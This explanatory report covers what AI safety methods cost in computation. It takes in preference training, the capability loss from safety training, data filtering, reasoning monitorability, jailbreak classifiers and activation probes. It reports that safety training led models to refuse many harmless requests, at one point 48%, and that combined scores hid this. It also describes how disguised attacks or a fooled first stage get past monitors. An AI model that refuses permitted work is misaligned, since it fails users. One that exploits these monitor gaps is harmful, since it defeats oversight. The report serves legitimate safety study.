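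Iterative DPO trains a separate preference model and uses it to label new answers over several rounds. In *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, Zhang, Zhou and Cai (September 2026) found that part of the method's advantage comes from the preference model itself, which judged answers more accurately than the model trained with DPO did. Their compromise, DP3O, trains the preference model but saves the work of generating new answers. It uses the preference model to replace each yes-or-no label with a probability, so that a close call counts for less than a clear win.

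In a test on a 2.8-billion-parameter model, plain DPO reached an average win rate of 63% after 0.92 hours of training, DP3O reached 68% after 1.55 hours, and iterative DPO reached 73% after 2.67 hours. DP3O took 42% less time than iterative DPO and about two-thirds more than plain DPO. It closed half the gap in win rate between them, though Zhang and colleagues call it comparable to the iterative method.

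Fresh answers are less useful when the labels are bad. When the researchers reversed 30% of the labels, DP3O overtook iterative DPO, with a win rate of 60% to 54%. When they reversed 45%, making the labels nearly random, iterative DPO's win rate fell to 11%, far below plain DPO's 38%. Iterative DPO's preference model had learned from the bad labels and then applied its errors to each new batch of answers.

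### GRPO and the methods in use

Much of the field has since returned to reinforcement learning, but without the critic. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) generates several answers to the same prompt and subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score. Suppose a model answers a mathematics problem four times and gets it right once. The scores are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with an average of 0.25. The correct answer gets +0.75 and each wrong one gets −0.25, so the algorithm makes the correct answer more likely and the wrong ones less likely. Some versions also divide these values by the spread of the scores. If all four answers are right or all are wrong, the model learns nothing from that prompt.

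Dropping the critic saves memory and makes the program simpler, but it saves less time because generating the answers still takes a long time. In *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (2026), a batch took 14.1 minutes with PPO and 12.9 minutes, about 9% less, with GRPO, which has no critic.

Whether GRPO needs less computation overall depends on how many answers the developer can generate per update. Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026) compared the two methods in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, using more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models. PPO generally did better with few answers per update, because the critic reduces random error. GRPO caught up as the number grew, and then needed less computation for the same performance. In mathematics, it matched or beat PPO at between 256 and 1,024 answers per update, depending on how heavily PPO relied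 on its critic. On longer tasks, where the model operated a computer through typed commands, it needed 2,048. A developer with a small computing budget may therefore be better off using a critic.

GRPO spread after the Chinese company DeepSeek used it to train its reasoning model R1, released in January 2025. Later that year, Lanchantin and colleagues described DPO and GRPO as the standard methods and said DPO was especially popular for open-ended tasks. Wei and colleagues wrote that open-source developers had largely abandoned critics by November 2026, although strong results from newer critic-based methods were reviving interest in them. Developers also combine methods. The Tulu 3 recipe, for example, uses DPO for general preferences and then PPO for tasks with checkable answers. Leading companies disclose little about how they train their models for safety, so the record mostly covers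 developers who publish their methods.

The tasks that made GRPO popular are unusually cheap to score because a program can check a mathematical answer. A developer who uses GRPO for safety still has to pay for a reward model or a judge. Leaving safety out of the reward can also weaken earlier safety training. Tulu 3's final training stage rewarded only correct mathematics and exact instruction-following, and the smaller model's average safety score fell from 87.2 to 85.5.

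## Does safety training still make models less capable?

Safety training can make a model worse at mathematics. The loss has little to do with how much compute the training uses. In one 2025 experiment, ten minutes of safety training on eight chips almost halved a model's average score on reasoning tests. Methods published since have reduced the loss to a point or two in most of the models tested. They have been less successful at stopping models from refusing harmless requests, which is also a loss of capability.

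### What InstructGPT lost

OpenAI met the problem in 2022. Training on human preferences made GPT-3 more useful to customers but worse at several standard tests. Ouyang and colleagues recovered most of the loss by mixing some of the old training into the new. While they trained the model towards answers that people preferred, they also trained it to predict text from GPT-3's original pretraining data, using eight pretraining examples for every practice answer. They called this version PPO-ptx. The largest model scored as follows:

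| Test | GPT-3 | Preference training alone | With pretraining text (PPO-ptx) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension (SQuADv2) | 69.8 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| Reasoning about a passage (DROP) | 35.3 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French-to-English translation | 39.9 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| Common sense (HellaSwag) | 79.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

The prompts in these tests included a few solved examples. Without them, the fix could be much less effective. The DROP score without examples fell from 27.5 to 13.1, and the fix raised it only to 15.2.

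Mixing in the old text doubled the time that reinforcement learning took, though this was still short compared with pretraining. It also slightly reduced the gains from preference training. On a test of common misconceptions, GPT-3 gave true and informative answers to 25% of questions, the preference-trained model to 75%, and the PPO-ptx model, which had the old text mixed in, to 69%. Ouyang and colleagues also tried a simpler fix, a stronger penalty for drifting from the starting model. On their smallest model, even 100 times the usual penalty did not restore the scores that preference training had lowered.

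Anthropic's early experiments, published in 2021 and 2022, suggested that the problem might shrink as models grew, because small models lost ability while larger ones lost little or even improved. Other researchers later reduced the loss by merging models (combining the parameters of different versions), but *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* notes that a slight loss remained.

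These results are now mostly of historical interest. The models were far weaker than today's. OpenAI also had not trained InstructGPT to refuse dangerous requests, and refusal training caused much of the later trouble.

### The safety tax on reasoning models

The problem returned with reasoning models, which write out long step-by-step reasoning before they answer. *Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studied s1.1-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters. Its developers had trained an ordinary chat model on worked solutions to hard problems, which made it much better at reasoning but also much more willing to answer harmful questions.

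Huang and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on 1,000 harmful questions, using one of two datasets. In DirectRefusal, every answer is a short, fixed thought followed by a refusal. In SafeChain, the refusal comes after long reasoning.

| Version of the model | Average reasoning score | Harmful questions answered harmfully |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8 | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4 | 60.4% |
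| Then trained on DirectRefusal | 32.5 | 0.8% |
| Then trained on SafeChain | 56.3 | 30.8% |

DirectRefusal almost eliminated harmful answers, but it left the model worse at reasoning than it was before its reasoning training. Training on a thousand examples of very short thinking may have led it to think less. One of the three reasoning tests has only 30 problems, so its scores are noisy, but the model's score on a 500-problem mathematics test also fell, from 91.6 to 48.8.

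The tax varied between two other models. After training on SafeChain, a DeepSeek model lost only one point on GPQA, a test of PhD-level science questions. Huang and colleagues suspect the loss was small because a related DeepSeek model had written the SafeChain answers, so they resembled what the model would have written anyway. But the DeepSeek model's rate of harmful answers fell only from 51% to 42%. The other model, LIMO, lost eight points on GPQA and gave harmful answers slightly more often than before.

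The training data contained only harmful questions, with no ordinary problems to help preserve the model's capabilities, as pretraining text did in PPO-ptx. A company would probably not train a product this way. But Huang and colleagues did not count refusals of harmless requests, so the full loss may have been larger than they measured.

### Methods that change less of the model

If training on unfamiliar answers makes a model less capable, training it on its own answers could help. In *ThinkSafe* (2026), the model writes refusals after being instructed to refuse, a separate safety model discards any that are unsafe, and the original model trains on the rest. Other researchers protect the model's reasoning directly. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* describes one method that, during safety training, freezes the parameters most important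 for reasoning.

Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, argue that even copying its own finished answers changes a model more than necessary. Whether it complies with a dangerous request usually depends on the first few words of its answer. Their method, OPSA, concentrates on those words in three steps:

1. The model answers a dangerous question in its usual way.
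2. A frozen copy of the model, with an extra instruction to be safe, calculates how likely it would be to write each word of that answer, or some other word in its place.
3. Training moves the model's probabilities towards the copy's.

The two versions already predict mostly the same words, so training mainly changes the words on which they differ, such as an opening "Sure" or "Here". For harmless questions, the copy's instruction is to be helpful.

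Fu and colleagues tested OPSA on five open models. The number in each name is the model's size in billions of parameters.

| Model | Reasoning score | Harmful answers | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 51.7 → 48.0 | 66% → 15% | 2% → 6% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 71.4 → 72.0 | 49% → 4% | 0% → 12% |
| Qwen3-8B | 84.0 → 86.6 | 27% → 2% | 1% → 6% |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | 61.2 → 60.9 | 73% → 32% | 1% → 6% |
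| R1-Distill-8B | 73.0 → 71.8 | 55% → 9% | 0% → 4% |

Training with OPSA lowered the models' reasoning scores by an average of 0.4 points, compared with 3.5 for ThinkSafe and 4.5 for SafeChain. The apparent gain for Qwen3-8B came entirely from two coding tests, while its mathematics and science scores fell slightly. Training on SafeChain raised one of those coding scores by almost as much, so the gain may reflect the test more than the model's ability.

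Protection was weaker against people trying to get around it. On Qwen3-8B, at least one prompt from a collection of human-written attacks worked for 62% of the harmful tasks tested, compared with 91% for ThinkSafe.

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, use reinforcement learning on safety and reasoning problems together. At each step, they calculate the change to the parameters that would most improve safety, s, and the change that would most improve reasoning, r. If the two conflict, they remove the part of s that works against r:

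corrected s = s − (s·r / r·r) × r, whenever s·r is negative

Suppose a model had only two parameters, with a safety change s = (3, −1) and a reasoning change r = (0, 2). The two changes conflict on the second parameter, which s would lower and r would raise. The corrected safety change is (3, 0), which keeps the change to the first parameter and leaves the second as it was. Strictly, this prevents losses in reasoning only when the steps are very small, and it protects only the kinds of reasoning included in the training problems.

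Sun and colleagues describe their method as "effectively eliminating the safety tax". A seven-billion-parameter model's average score on general tests fell only from 65.5 to 64.8, though its score on one coding test fell from 39.8 to 33.7. When they trained the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1, its score on a test of general knowledge fell from 86.6 to 85.3. These losses are small for a large improvement in safety, but the average score does not include refusals.

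### Counting refusals of harmless requests

The seven-billion-parameter model refused about 5% of the harmless requests in three tests before training with SAVeR², and 48% after. Adding harmless but suspicious-looking requests to the training data lowered the refusal rate to 22%, and the average safety score fell from 99 to 96. The safety scores in the paper's main comparison match those of the version that refused 48%, and anyone who read only that comparison would think the tax had almost disappeared.

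These tests use requests that look dangerous, such as a programmer's question about how to kill a computer process, so ordinary users would get far fewer refusals. But nurses, chemists and security engineers ask questions like these at work, and a refusal can make the model useless to them.

To measure the tax fairly, researchers need to start every method from the same model and give each the same training effort, including data, computing time and attempts to find good settings. They then need to test ability, safety and refusals of harmless requests, and compare the results with the starting model and with rival methods. Fu and colleagues came fairly close by using the same starting models, source of prompts and number of passes through the data. But OPSA has to generate new answers throughout training, so it probably used more computing power than ThinkSafe.

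The choice of comparison also affects how their results look. OPSA refused 2.9 percentage points fewer harmless requests than ThinkSafe on average, but all five models still refused more of them than before safety training. Combining the results into one score can also hide these refusals. On Qwen3-1.7B, OPSA's combined safety score was three points better than ThinkSafe's, even though OPSA refused 12% of harmless requests and ThinkSafe refused 5%.

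### Removing dangerous material before pretraining

A developer can also keep dangerous knowledge out of a model by filtering its pretraining text. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried this with biology that could help someone make a weapon. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on filtered text and some on unfiltered text.

Their full filter works in two stages. A program first searches each document for terms from a list, such as "pathogen". About 92% of pretraining documents contain too few of these terms to need another check. A small language model then classifies the rest to determine which to remove. This second stage used an estimated 0.83% of the computing power needed for training. The percentage should be lower for bigger models, because the computing power needed for filtering depends on the amount of text. Training a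 model ten times larger on the same text would take about ten times as much computing power, but filtering would take no more, so the percentage would fall to about 0.08%.

O'Brien and colleagues found that the filtered models lost no ability on tests unrelated to biology, including common sense and reading comprehension. The models also still did badly on questions about biological threats after the researchers tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning them on 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of relevant scientific text, more than ten times as much as earlier safeguards had withstood. But the models could use dangerous information in their prompts, so filtering is less useful for a model that can search the web. They were also small and deliberately undertrained by commercial standards, so it is hard to know whether a leading model would lose as little.

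Anthropic ran a similar experiment on information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, trained pairs of models on equal numbers of documents, one model on filtered data and the other on unfiltered data. The filter reduced accuracy on multiple-choice questions about dangerous topics from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would give 25%, so the filter removed about a third of the knowledge the test could detect. The filtered model showed no significant loss on harmless tests, though the mathematics results were noisy.

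Cost affected Chen and colleagues' choice of filter, though they do not report the filter's computing cost. The most accurate classifier in their initial tests used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was too expensive to run on all the pretraining text, so they used a much smaller model that was nearly as accurate. When they had Claude check the smaller model's decisions, the result was worse, possibly because they had tested the classifiers on artificial documents that differed from real ones.

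The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists filtering mistakes and damage to data quality as further drawbacks of filtering, and notes that the method seems to work better for broad areas of knowledge than for narrow behaviours. A filter that removes whole documents also removes any useful material in them. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reduces this loss by filtering individual tokens. It also reports that a developer could later teach a filtered model the missing material at reasonable cost, for example to serve approved biologists, but that this would be quite expensive for an attacker.

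### Keeping the model's reasoning readable

Developers may also have to use a smaller model that reasons for longer so that its written reasoning is easier to check for misbehaviour, a trade-off known as the "monitorability tax". In *Monitoring Monitorability*, Guan, Wang and colleagues developed tests of how much an observer can learn from the reasoning. In one type, researchers give the model a hint and check whether an observer can tell that the hint changed its answer.

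OpenAI trained a series of models whose pretraining compute varied by a factor of about 100, then gave them all reinforcement learning on the same problems. It ran each model with different amounts of reasoning. Among models that did equally well in mathematics, science and programming, the smaller ones were generally easier to monitor. This may be because a larger model does more computation for each word it writes, so more of its work can happen without appearing in the text. The size of this difference is uncertain because OpenAI trained each model only once and one of the middle-sized models did not fit the pattern.

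More capable models are not always harder to monitor. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) found only a weak relationship between capability and monitorability, and it varied with the model and the task. In one case, training a small model to follow instructions made it highly monitorable but substantially reduced its performance.

A developer may be able to limit the extra computation to the answers that someone decides to check. OpenAI found that it could learn more about a model's behaviour by asking the model a follow-up question, such as whether it had used the hint, and reading the reasoning behind the reply. The reply alone was less informative. OpenAI has tried only a few kinds of question.

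## How did monitoring for misuse become cheap?

People can often jailbreak a model, which means tricking it into answering dangerous requests it was trained to refuse. A developer can catch jailbreaks with a classifier, a model that judges whether a prompt or answer is harmful, and block whatever it flags. The simplest classifier is another language model that reads everything, but one as large as the model it guards can double the cost of each answer. Between January 2025 and January 2026, Anthropic reduced the overhead of its classifiers for the most dangerous subjects from about 24% to about 1%. It published the cost, the refusal rate and the results of human attacks at each stage, which makes this the best-documented case of a safety method becoming cheaper.

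### The first Constitutional Classifiers

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) set out to stop AI models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They worried most about universal jailbreaks, which work on nearly every question in a subject. Someone who wants to build a weapon but lacks the training needs reliable answers to a long series of questions, and a jailbreak that works only occasionally does not provide them.

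As in Constitutional AI, the constitution is a set of written rules, here a list of what to allow and what to block. It allows explaining high-school chemistry, for example, but not purifying restricted chemicals. The researchers had a language model use the list to write example prompts and answers. They translated and paraphrased these, added known jailbreaks to them, and fine-tuned two language models on the results. One model checks the prompt, and the other scores the answer after every token, so it can stop a harmful answer partway and users don't have to wait for a check at the end.

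Anthropic offered up to $15,000 to anyone who found a universal jailbreak. About 183 people actively took part and spent an estimated total of more than 3,000 hours trying. None of them got the model to answer all ten test questions in even half the detail that an unguarded model gave. But the prototype they attacked was too impractical to sell, because its classifiers were as large as the model they guarded and it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai.

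Sharma and colleagues then built a more practical version with a smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, and a much longer list of permitted content. This version added 23.7% to the compute needed to run Claude 3.5 Sonnet and raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations. In automated tests on chemical weapons, it cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. The 3,000 hours of human attacks had tested the earlier version. Anthropic later wrote that a bounty programme for this generation of classifiers had found one universal jailbreak.

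For a company with thin margins, an overhead of 23.7% could eliminate nearly all the profit.

### Four versions of one system

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe three rounds of changes at Anthropic. They rebuilt the first-generation system as a baseline and set its compute use at 100. A "serious vulnerability" in the table is an attack that got answers to more than five of eight test questions, each at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's answer.

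| System | Relative compute | Serious vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | User requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with a probe | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The original classifiers judged prompts and answers separately, and Anthropic's testers had found attacks that exploited this. The first change was to use an exchange classifier, which reads each answer together with its prompt. A Haiku-sized model replaced the fairly small one that had checked answers. This increased the computation required by half, but the rate of serious vulnerabilities fell by about half.

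The next two changes lowered the cost of monitoring. The first was a cascade, in which a classifier that needs little compute screens everything and passes only suspicious cases to one that needs more. In the final version, the screening classifier is a probe, which uses numbers the monitored model has already computed.

Anthropic reports that refusals fell 87%, from 0.38% of requests in the original paper to 0.05%. But the rebuilt first-generation system already refused only 0.073%, so most of the drop came before any of the changes in the table. The final version refused slightly more than the two before it. The 0.38% and 0.05% figures are only loosely comparable, because the first came from a small sample and a system trained on a different constitution.

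If the first system's overhead was 23.7% and the last needs 3.5% as much computation, the last system's overhead should be about 0.8%. This is only an inference, because the four systems were not all used with the same model, and a classifier of a given size adds a larger percentage to a small model's computation than to a large one's. Anthropic's own estimate is similar, at roughly 1% for traffic on Claude Opus 4.

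These classifiers cover only weapons capable of mass harm. A company that also wanted to screen for fraud or hacking would have to send more conversations to the expensive second stage or train more classifiers.

### What a cascade saves

The cost of a cascade follows a simple formula, which Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, used in earlier work at Anthropic:

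cost = C1 + f × C2

C1 is the cost of the first stage, C2 is the cost of the second, and f is the fraction of traffic that the first stage passes on. The formula can leave out harmful requests because they are a tiny share of real traffic.

In Anthropic's two-stage system, the first classifier cost about a third as much to run as the second and passed about 10% of traffic on to it. If the second classifier costs 1 unit per conversation, the two-stage system costs 0.33 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.43 units, or about 43% of the cost of running the second classifier on everything. A false alarm at the first stage uses a little more computation but does not cause a refusal, so the developer can set the first classifier to flag conversations on weak evidence.

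Moving from the exchange classifier to the cascade cut costs by a factor of 5.4. A newer second-stage model and better engineering alone accounted for a factor of three, which is more than the cascade itself saved.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues report that the first stage used 0.33 of the 0.43 units of compute, or 77%. Passing on fewer conversations to the second stage could therefore save at most the other 23%. To save much more, Anthropic needed a first stage that used almost no compute.

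With a probe, C1 is close to zero. The final system passed on about 5.5% of traffic, so the formula gives a cost of 0.055 units, about an eighth of 0.43. Anthropic reports the same eightfold reduction.

### How a probe works

As a language model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. The model uses them to choose its next word and then normally discards them. They contain a lot of information about the text, often including whether it is dangerous. A probe is a very small classifier that takes these activations as input.

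The simplest kind is a linear probe. It multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and adds a constant:

score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + b

The a's are the activations for one token, and training sets the w's and b. The S-shaped formula that turns reward scores into preferences also turns this score into a probability that the conversation is harmful. For example, a score of 3 becomes a probability of 95%.

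Cunningham, Wei and colleagues improved this design by smoothing the scores so that a single odd word can't set off the alarm. During training, they averaged each token's score with those of the 15 tokens before it. In use, they replaced this with a running average, because it requires the system to store only one number between tokens.

They also changed the loss. Each training conversation has one label, harmful or harmless, but the probe has to give a score after every token. A harmful conversation may start with a polite greeting, and ordinary training would push the probe to score that greeting as harmful. To prevent this, they weighted each token in proportion to e^(smoothed score), so that the tokens with the highest scores count most.

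Suppose a conversation has three tokens, with smoothed scores of −4, 0 and 3. The weights are then about 0.1%, 5% and 95%. If the conversation is harmful, the weighted loss is only 0.08, because the token with the most weight has a correctly high score. A plain average would give 1.59, mostly because of the low score on the first token. If the conversation is harmless, the weighted loss is 2.93, compared with 1.25 for a plain average. The probe therefore learns to keep scores low until there is evidence of harm and to avoid confident false alarms.

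A probe that reads every layer of Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with four billion parameters, small for a language model, needs about 8 billion. The probe needs roughly 21,000 times less computation because it reuses what Gemma has already computed from the text.

Anthropic tested a probe on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming. About 1.4% of attacks succeeded, almost as few as with a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, but the probe flagged harmless scientific questions more often. The probe and the classifier made different mistakes, so combining their scores worked better than using either alone. The second stage of the final system uses a weighted average of the two scores, 55% from the probe and 45% from the classifier.

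A single probe can also work as a cascade. In *Beyond Linear Probes*, Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025) start with a linear score and add terms for combinations of two activations, then three, and so on. The calculation stops as soon as the probability is close enough to 0 or 1, so only ambiguous prompts need the later terms. Stopping early performed about as well as calculating every term for every prompt, and used only slightly more parameters on average than a linear probe.

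### Did the cheaper versions protect as well?

The vulnerability rates in the table fall steadily, but they rest on very few discoveries:

| System | Serious vulnerabilities | Attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers | 13 | 695,000 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 |
| Cascade with a probe | 1 | 198,000 |

These numbers are too small to rank the systems precisely. If the final system had been as vulnerable as the first, 198,000 attempts would have produced about four discoveries on average, but one or none about 12% of the time, assuming that each discovery was independent. The gap between the final system and the two before it is even less certain. At the two-stage system's rate, the final test would have produced 1.7 discoveries on average, and it produced one.

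Anthropic also changed the tests for the two later systems. It replaced four of the eight questions, gave participants sample questions with marking guides and raised the top reward to $35,000. These changes probably made the attackers more effective, which would make the later results more impressive. The cascade did worse than the exchange classifier on another measure, because its serious vulnerabilities took less time to find, an average of 33 hours, although the two systems' rates were nearly identical.

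A bounty also measures only what its participants can do. No participant found a jailbreak that got the two-stage system to answer all eight questions in detail. Experts outside the programme later found universal jailbreaks for it, though Cunningham, Wei and colleagues note that this took substantial effort and automated tools. Nobody found a universal jailbreak for the final system in about 1,700 hours of red-teaming. That is good evidence that it resists skilled amateurs and many professionals, but other experts might still break it, as they did the two-stage system after it passed its bounty.

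The most defensible conclusion is that the final system costs far less than the first and is probably at least as strong. Researchers would need to test many more attacks to show that it is stronger than the two-stage version.

A cascade can also introduce a weakness. If an attacker learns to fool the first stage, the conversation never reaches the stronger second stage. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues warned of this when they first tried probes. In their tests, a cascade sometimes did better than its second stage alone because the two stages made different mistakes. But the attackers who produced the test data were not trying to fool those probes.

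### Google's probes for Gemini

Google DeepMind reached a similar design for a different danger. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to spot prompts asking Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with cyberattacks. Attackers and security staff ask similar questions, so it is hard to catch attacks without annoying customers. The researchers therefore counted a false alarm on ordinary traffic as ten times worse than a missed attack.

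The best probes had an average error close to that of Gemini 2.5 Flash used as a monitor, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. The researchers also built a cascade that uses the probe's result when its score is very high or very low and sends the rest to Flash. The cascade made fewer errors than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, though the results were highly uncertain. Google has since put probes based on this work into its public Gemini products.

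Simple probes failed badly on long prompts. A programmer may paste in an entire codebase, and an attacker can hide a short harmful request inside one. Suppose a probe averages its scores over all tokens, and 50 harmful tokens score 10 each while every other token scores −1. The average is 4.5 in a prompt of 100 tokens, which is high enough to flag it, but −0.99 in a prompt of 100,000 tokens, so the probe misses the attack.

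Taking the highest score instead creates the opposite problem, because a long prompt has more chances to produce a high score by accident. Kramár and colleagues compromised by averaging the scores over windows of ten tokens and using the highest average.

| Monitor | Attacks missed in long prompts | Ordinary long prompts flagged | Disguised attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe that averages all tokens | 99% | 0.5% | 48% |
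| Probe that uses only the highest-scoring tokens | 0% | 82% | 39% |
| Probe that uses the highest ten-token window | 3% | 1.2% | 42% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6% | 0.7% | 21% |

Training a probe directly on long prompts also solved the problem, but it made training 22 times more expensive, because the activations for a million tokens don't fit in a chip's memory. The window design needed only short training prompts. The researchers also used AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites and tests programs, to try about 2,500 designs. It found one that performed about as well as theirs. Designing a cheap monitor is well suited to automation because a computer can score each attempt.

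The result in the last column of the table is more worrying. The chosen probe missed twice as many attacks as Flash did when another model had rewritten each attack to disguise it. Kramár and colleagues state that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence. The low average error mostly reflects ordinary traffic and known kinds of attack.

Anthropic argues that internal activations are harder for an attacker to manipulate than a model's final answer. The Gemini results give little support to this as a general rule. Anthropic's final system survived a direct attack by people, but it used a second-stage classifier as well as a probe and guarded against a narrower set of requests.

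### Running probes in a real service

A probe adds almost no arithmetic, but a working service also has to move the activations, schedule the extra calculations and hold back each word until its score arrives.

Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, measured how much a probe slows the model it monitors at the company Reflection AI. The probe has about 350,000 parameters, and the model has 501 billion. With 64 people using the service at once, running the probe on the same four chips as the model reduced output by 4.8% and raised the typical wait for the first word from 288 to 385 milliseconds.

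Moving the probe to a fifth chip cut the loss to 0.6%, the figure in the paper's summary. But the extra chip increases the number of chips by 25%, so output per chip falls by about a fifth. For a service of this size, the shared arrangement is much cheaper.

The probe caught 93.1% of harmful passages in long sessions where a model used software tools. Kimi K3, a much larger general-purpose language model, caught 72.7% when the researchers used it as a monitor. Both were set to flag no more than 5% of harmless sessions in a difficult validation set. The probe had an advantage because it had trained on more than a million passages about cyber misuse, which a language model had labelled by working through a long series of questions. Each label took far more computation than a Kimi K3 verdict, but the labelling happened only once, before deployment, and the probe learned to imitate it.

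On short, isolated requests, Kimi K3 and two other language models did better than the probe when false alarms had to be rare. They also flagged fewer harmless coding sessions (at most 0.09%, compared with the probe's 0.56%), though they classified each session as a whole instead of monitoring it continuously.

Alfano and colleagues also replayed attacks that had worked on the unmonitored model. If an attack counts as blocked when the probe flags it by the end of the answer, the probe cut the success rate from 8.27% to 0.56%. The attacker had received no feedback from the probe, so someone who could test attacks against it would probably do better.

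Developers may want many monitors at once, such as one for each kind of misuse. In *GATEWATCH*, Spanioli and David (2026) ran 1,000 monitors beside a nine-billion-parameter model and kept 97–98% of its normal output. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that translates activations into features that people can often name, such as "this is a special offer". Each monitor is a short logical rule over a few features. For example, a rule might flag a message as spam if it contains an offer and does not end with a person's name. The system computes each feature once and reuses it in every rule that includes it, so adding another rule takes very little extra computation.

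Some of the 1,000 monitors were artificial, because this test measured only speed. In separate tests on 24 general tasks, such as detecting spam and clickbait, the rules were right 80.5% of the time, compared with 83.8% for the best ordinary probes. Nobody has yet tested the rules on real safety monitoring.

False alarms could still make it impractical to run 1,000 monitors, even if computation no longer does. Anthropic's system may wrongly flag up to 0.05% of requests. If each of the 1,000 monitors had that error rate and their mistakes were unrelated, together they would flag 39% of harmless requests. A developer would need much more accurate monitors, or another stage to check their alarms.

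### When the model changes

A separate classifier works the same way whichever model wrote the text it reads, but a probe depends on one model's activations, which can change whenever the developer updates that model.

In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained probes on two small open models, updated the models in 12 common ways and tested the old probes on the new versions. Duan measured how often a probe gave a harmful example a higher score than a harmless one. This rate fell by at least five percentage points in 43–54% of cases after fine-tuning, depending on the fine-tuning method. It fell that far in 1–3% of cases after quantization, which stores a model's numbers less precisely to save memory.

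Some probes were much more fragile than others. Performance dropped sharply in 57% of cases for probes that detected private information, compared with 8% for probes that separated safe requests from similar-looking unsafe ones.

The damage was easy to repair. Fine-tuning had usually moved the useful information elsewhere in the activations without destroying it. Duan lined up the new activations with the old ones, using no new labels, and this fixed all 111 cases that needed repair in a follow-up test. The two models had only two billion and seven billion parameters, so the repair may be harder on a leading model.

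A second group of researchers reported the same pattern in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026). Fine-tuning a model on 256 examples of refusals reduced ordinary probes' performance by 8.1 points in one case, while quantization alone reduced it much less. Probes that compare each prompt's activations with those of a fixed set of reference examples held up better.

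The alarm threshold needs checking too. An update might raise every score slightly, so that the probe still ranks prompts correctly but flags many more harmless ones. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) measures this change in false alarms. When a Qwen model was updated from its base version to its instruction-following version, the false-alarm rate stayed within a factor of two, although earlier researchers had found that probes became less accurate at most layers after the same update. A developer therefore has to test both accuracy and false alarms after each round of fine-tuning, which adds staff time and delay that the 1% overhead does not include.

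### OpenAI's more expensive monitor

Some monitoring still took a lot of compute in late 2025. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) states that safety reasoning had used as much as 16% of total compute in some recent launches. If that total includes the safety reasoning itself, monitoring added up to about 19% to the compute used for everything else, not far below the overhead of Anthropic's first classifiers.

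OpenAI's monitor, Safety Reasoner, is a language model that reads a written policy and reasons about whether content breaks it. For biology and self-harm, OpenAI also uses a cascade, in which small classifiers first pick out content on the subject and Safety Reasoner examines only that. Safety Reasoner also checks images and Sora 2 videos step by step as they are generated.

The extra computation lets OpenAI change its written policy faster than it could retrain a classifier. It often launches a product with strict rules and a lot of checking, then adjusts the rules as it learns how people use the product. The 16% is the top of a range for launches, so the usual figure may be much lower.

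Reasoning does not always make the monitor more accurate. OpenAI found that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels could beat its open reasoning monitors. A trained classifier or probe is probably cheaper and better for a well-understood danger with plenty of examples. But a developer may have no examples of a new danger, and a model that can apply a newly written policy may then be worth the higher price.

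## Have safety evaluations become cheaper?

A safety evaluation tests what a model does or could do, usually before the developer releases it. Fixed lists of questions have become much cheaper to run, because a few dozen questions can often rank models almost as well as several thousand. But tests of agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with software tools, have become more expensive. Researchers can now build tests of open-ended behaviour, such as flattery or deception, in days, but these tests rely on AI judges that can be badly wrong.

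### How adaptive testing picks a question

In a typical safety benchmark, a model answers a fixed list of prompts and a judge marks each answer safe or unsafe. The AIR-Bench 2024 benchmark has 5,694 prompts, so testing 82 models on it produces about 467,000 answers. Most of these answers are little help in telling which model is safer, because nearly every model passes the easy prompts and fails the hard ones.

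Item response theory, a set of methods from human exams, measures how much each question reveals. The two-parameter version predicts the chance that a model answers a question safely:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

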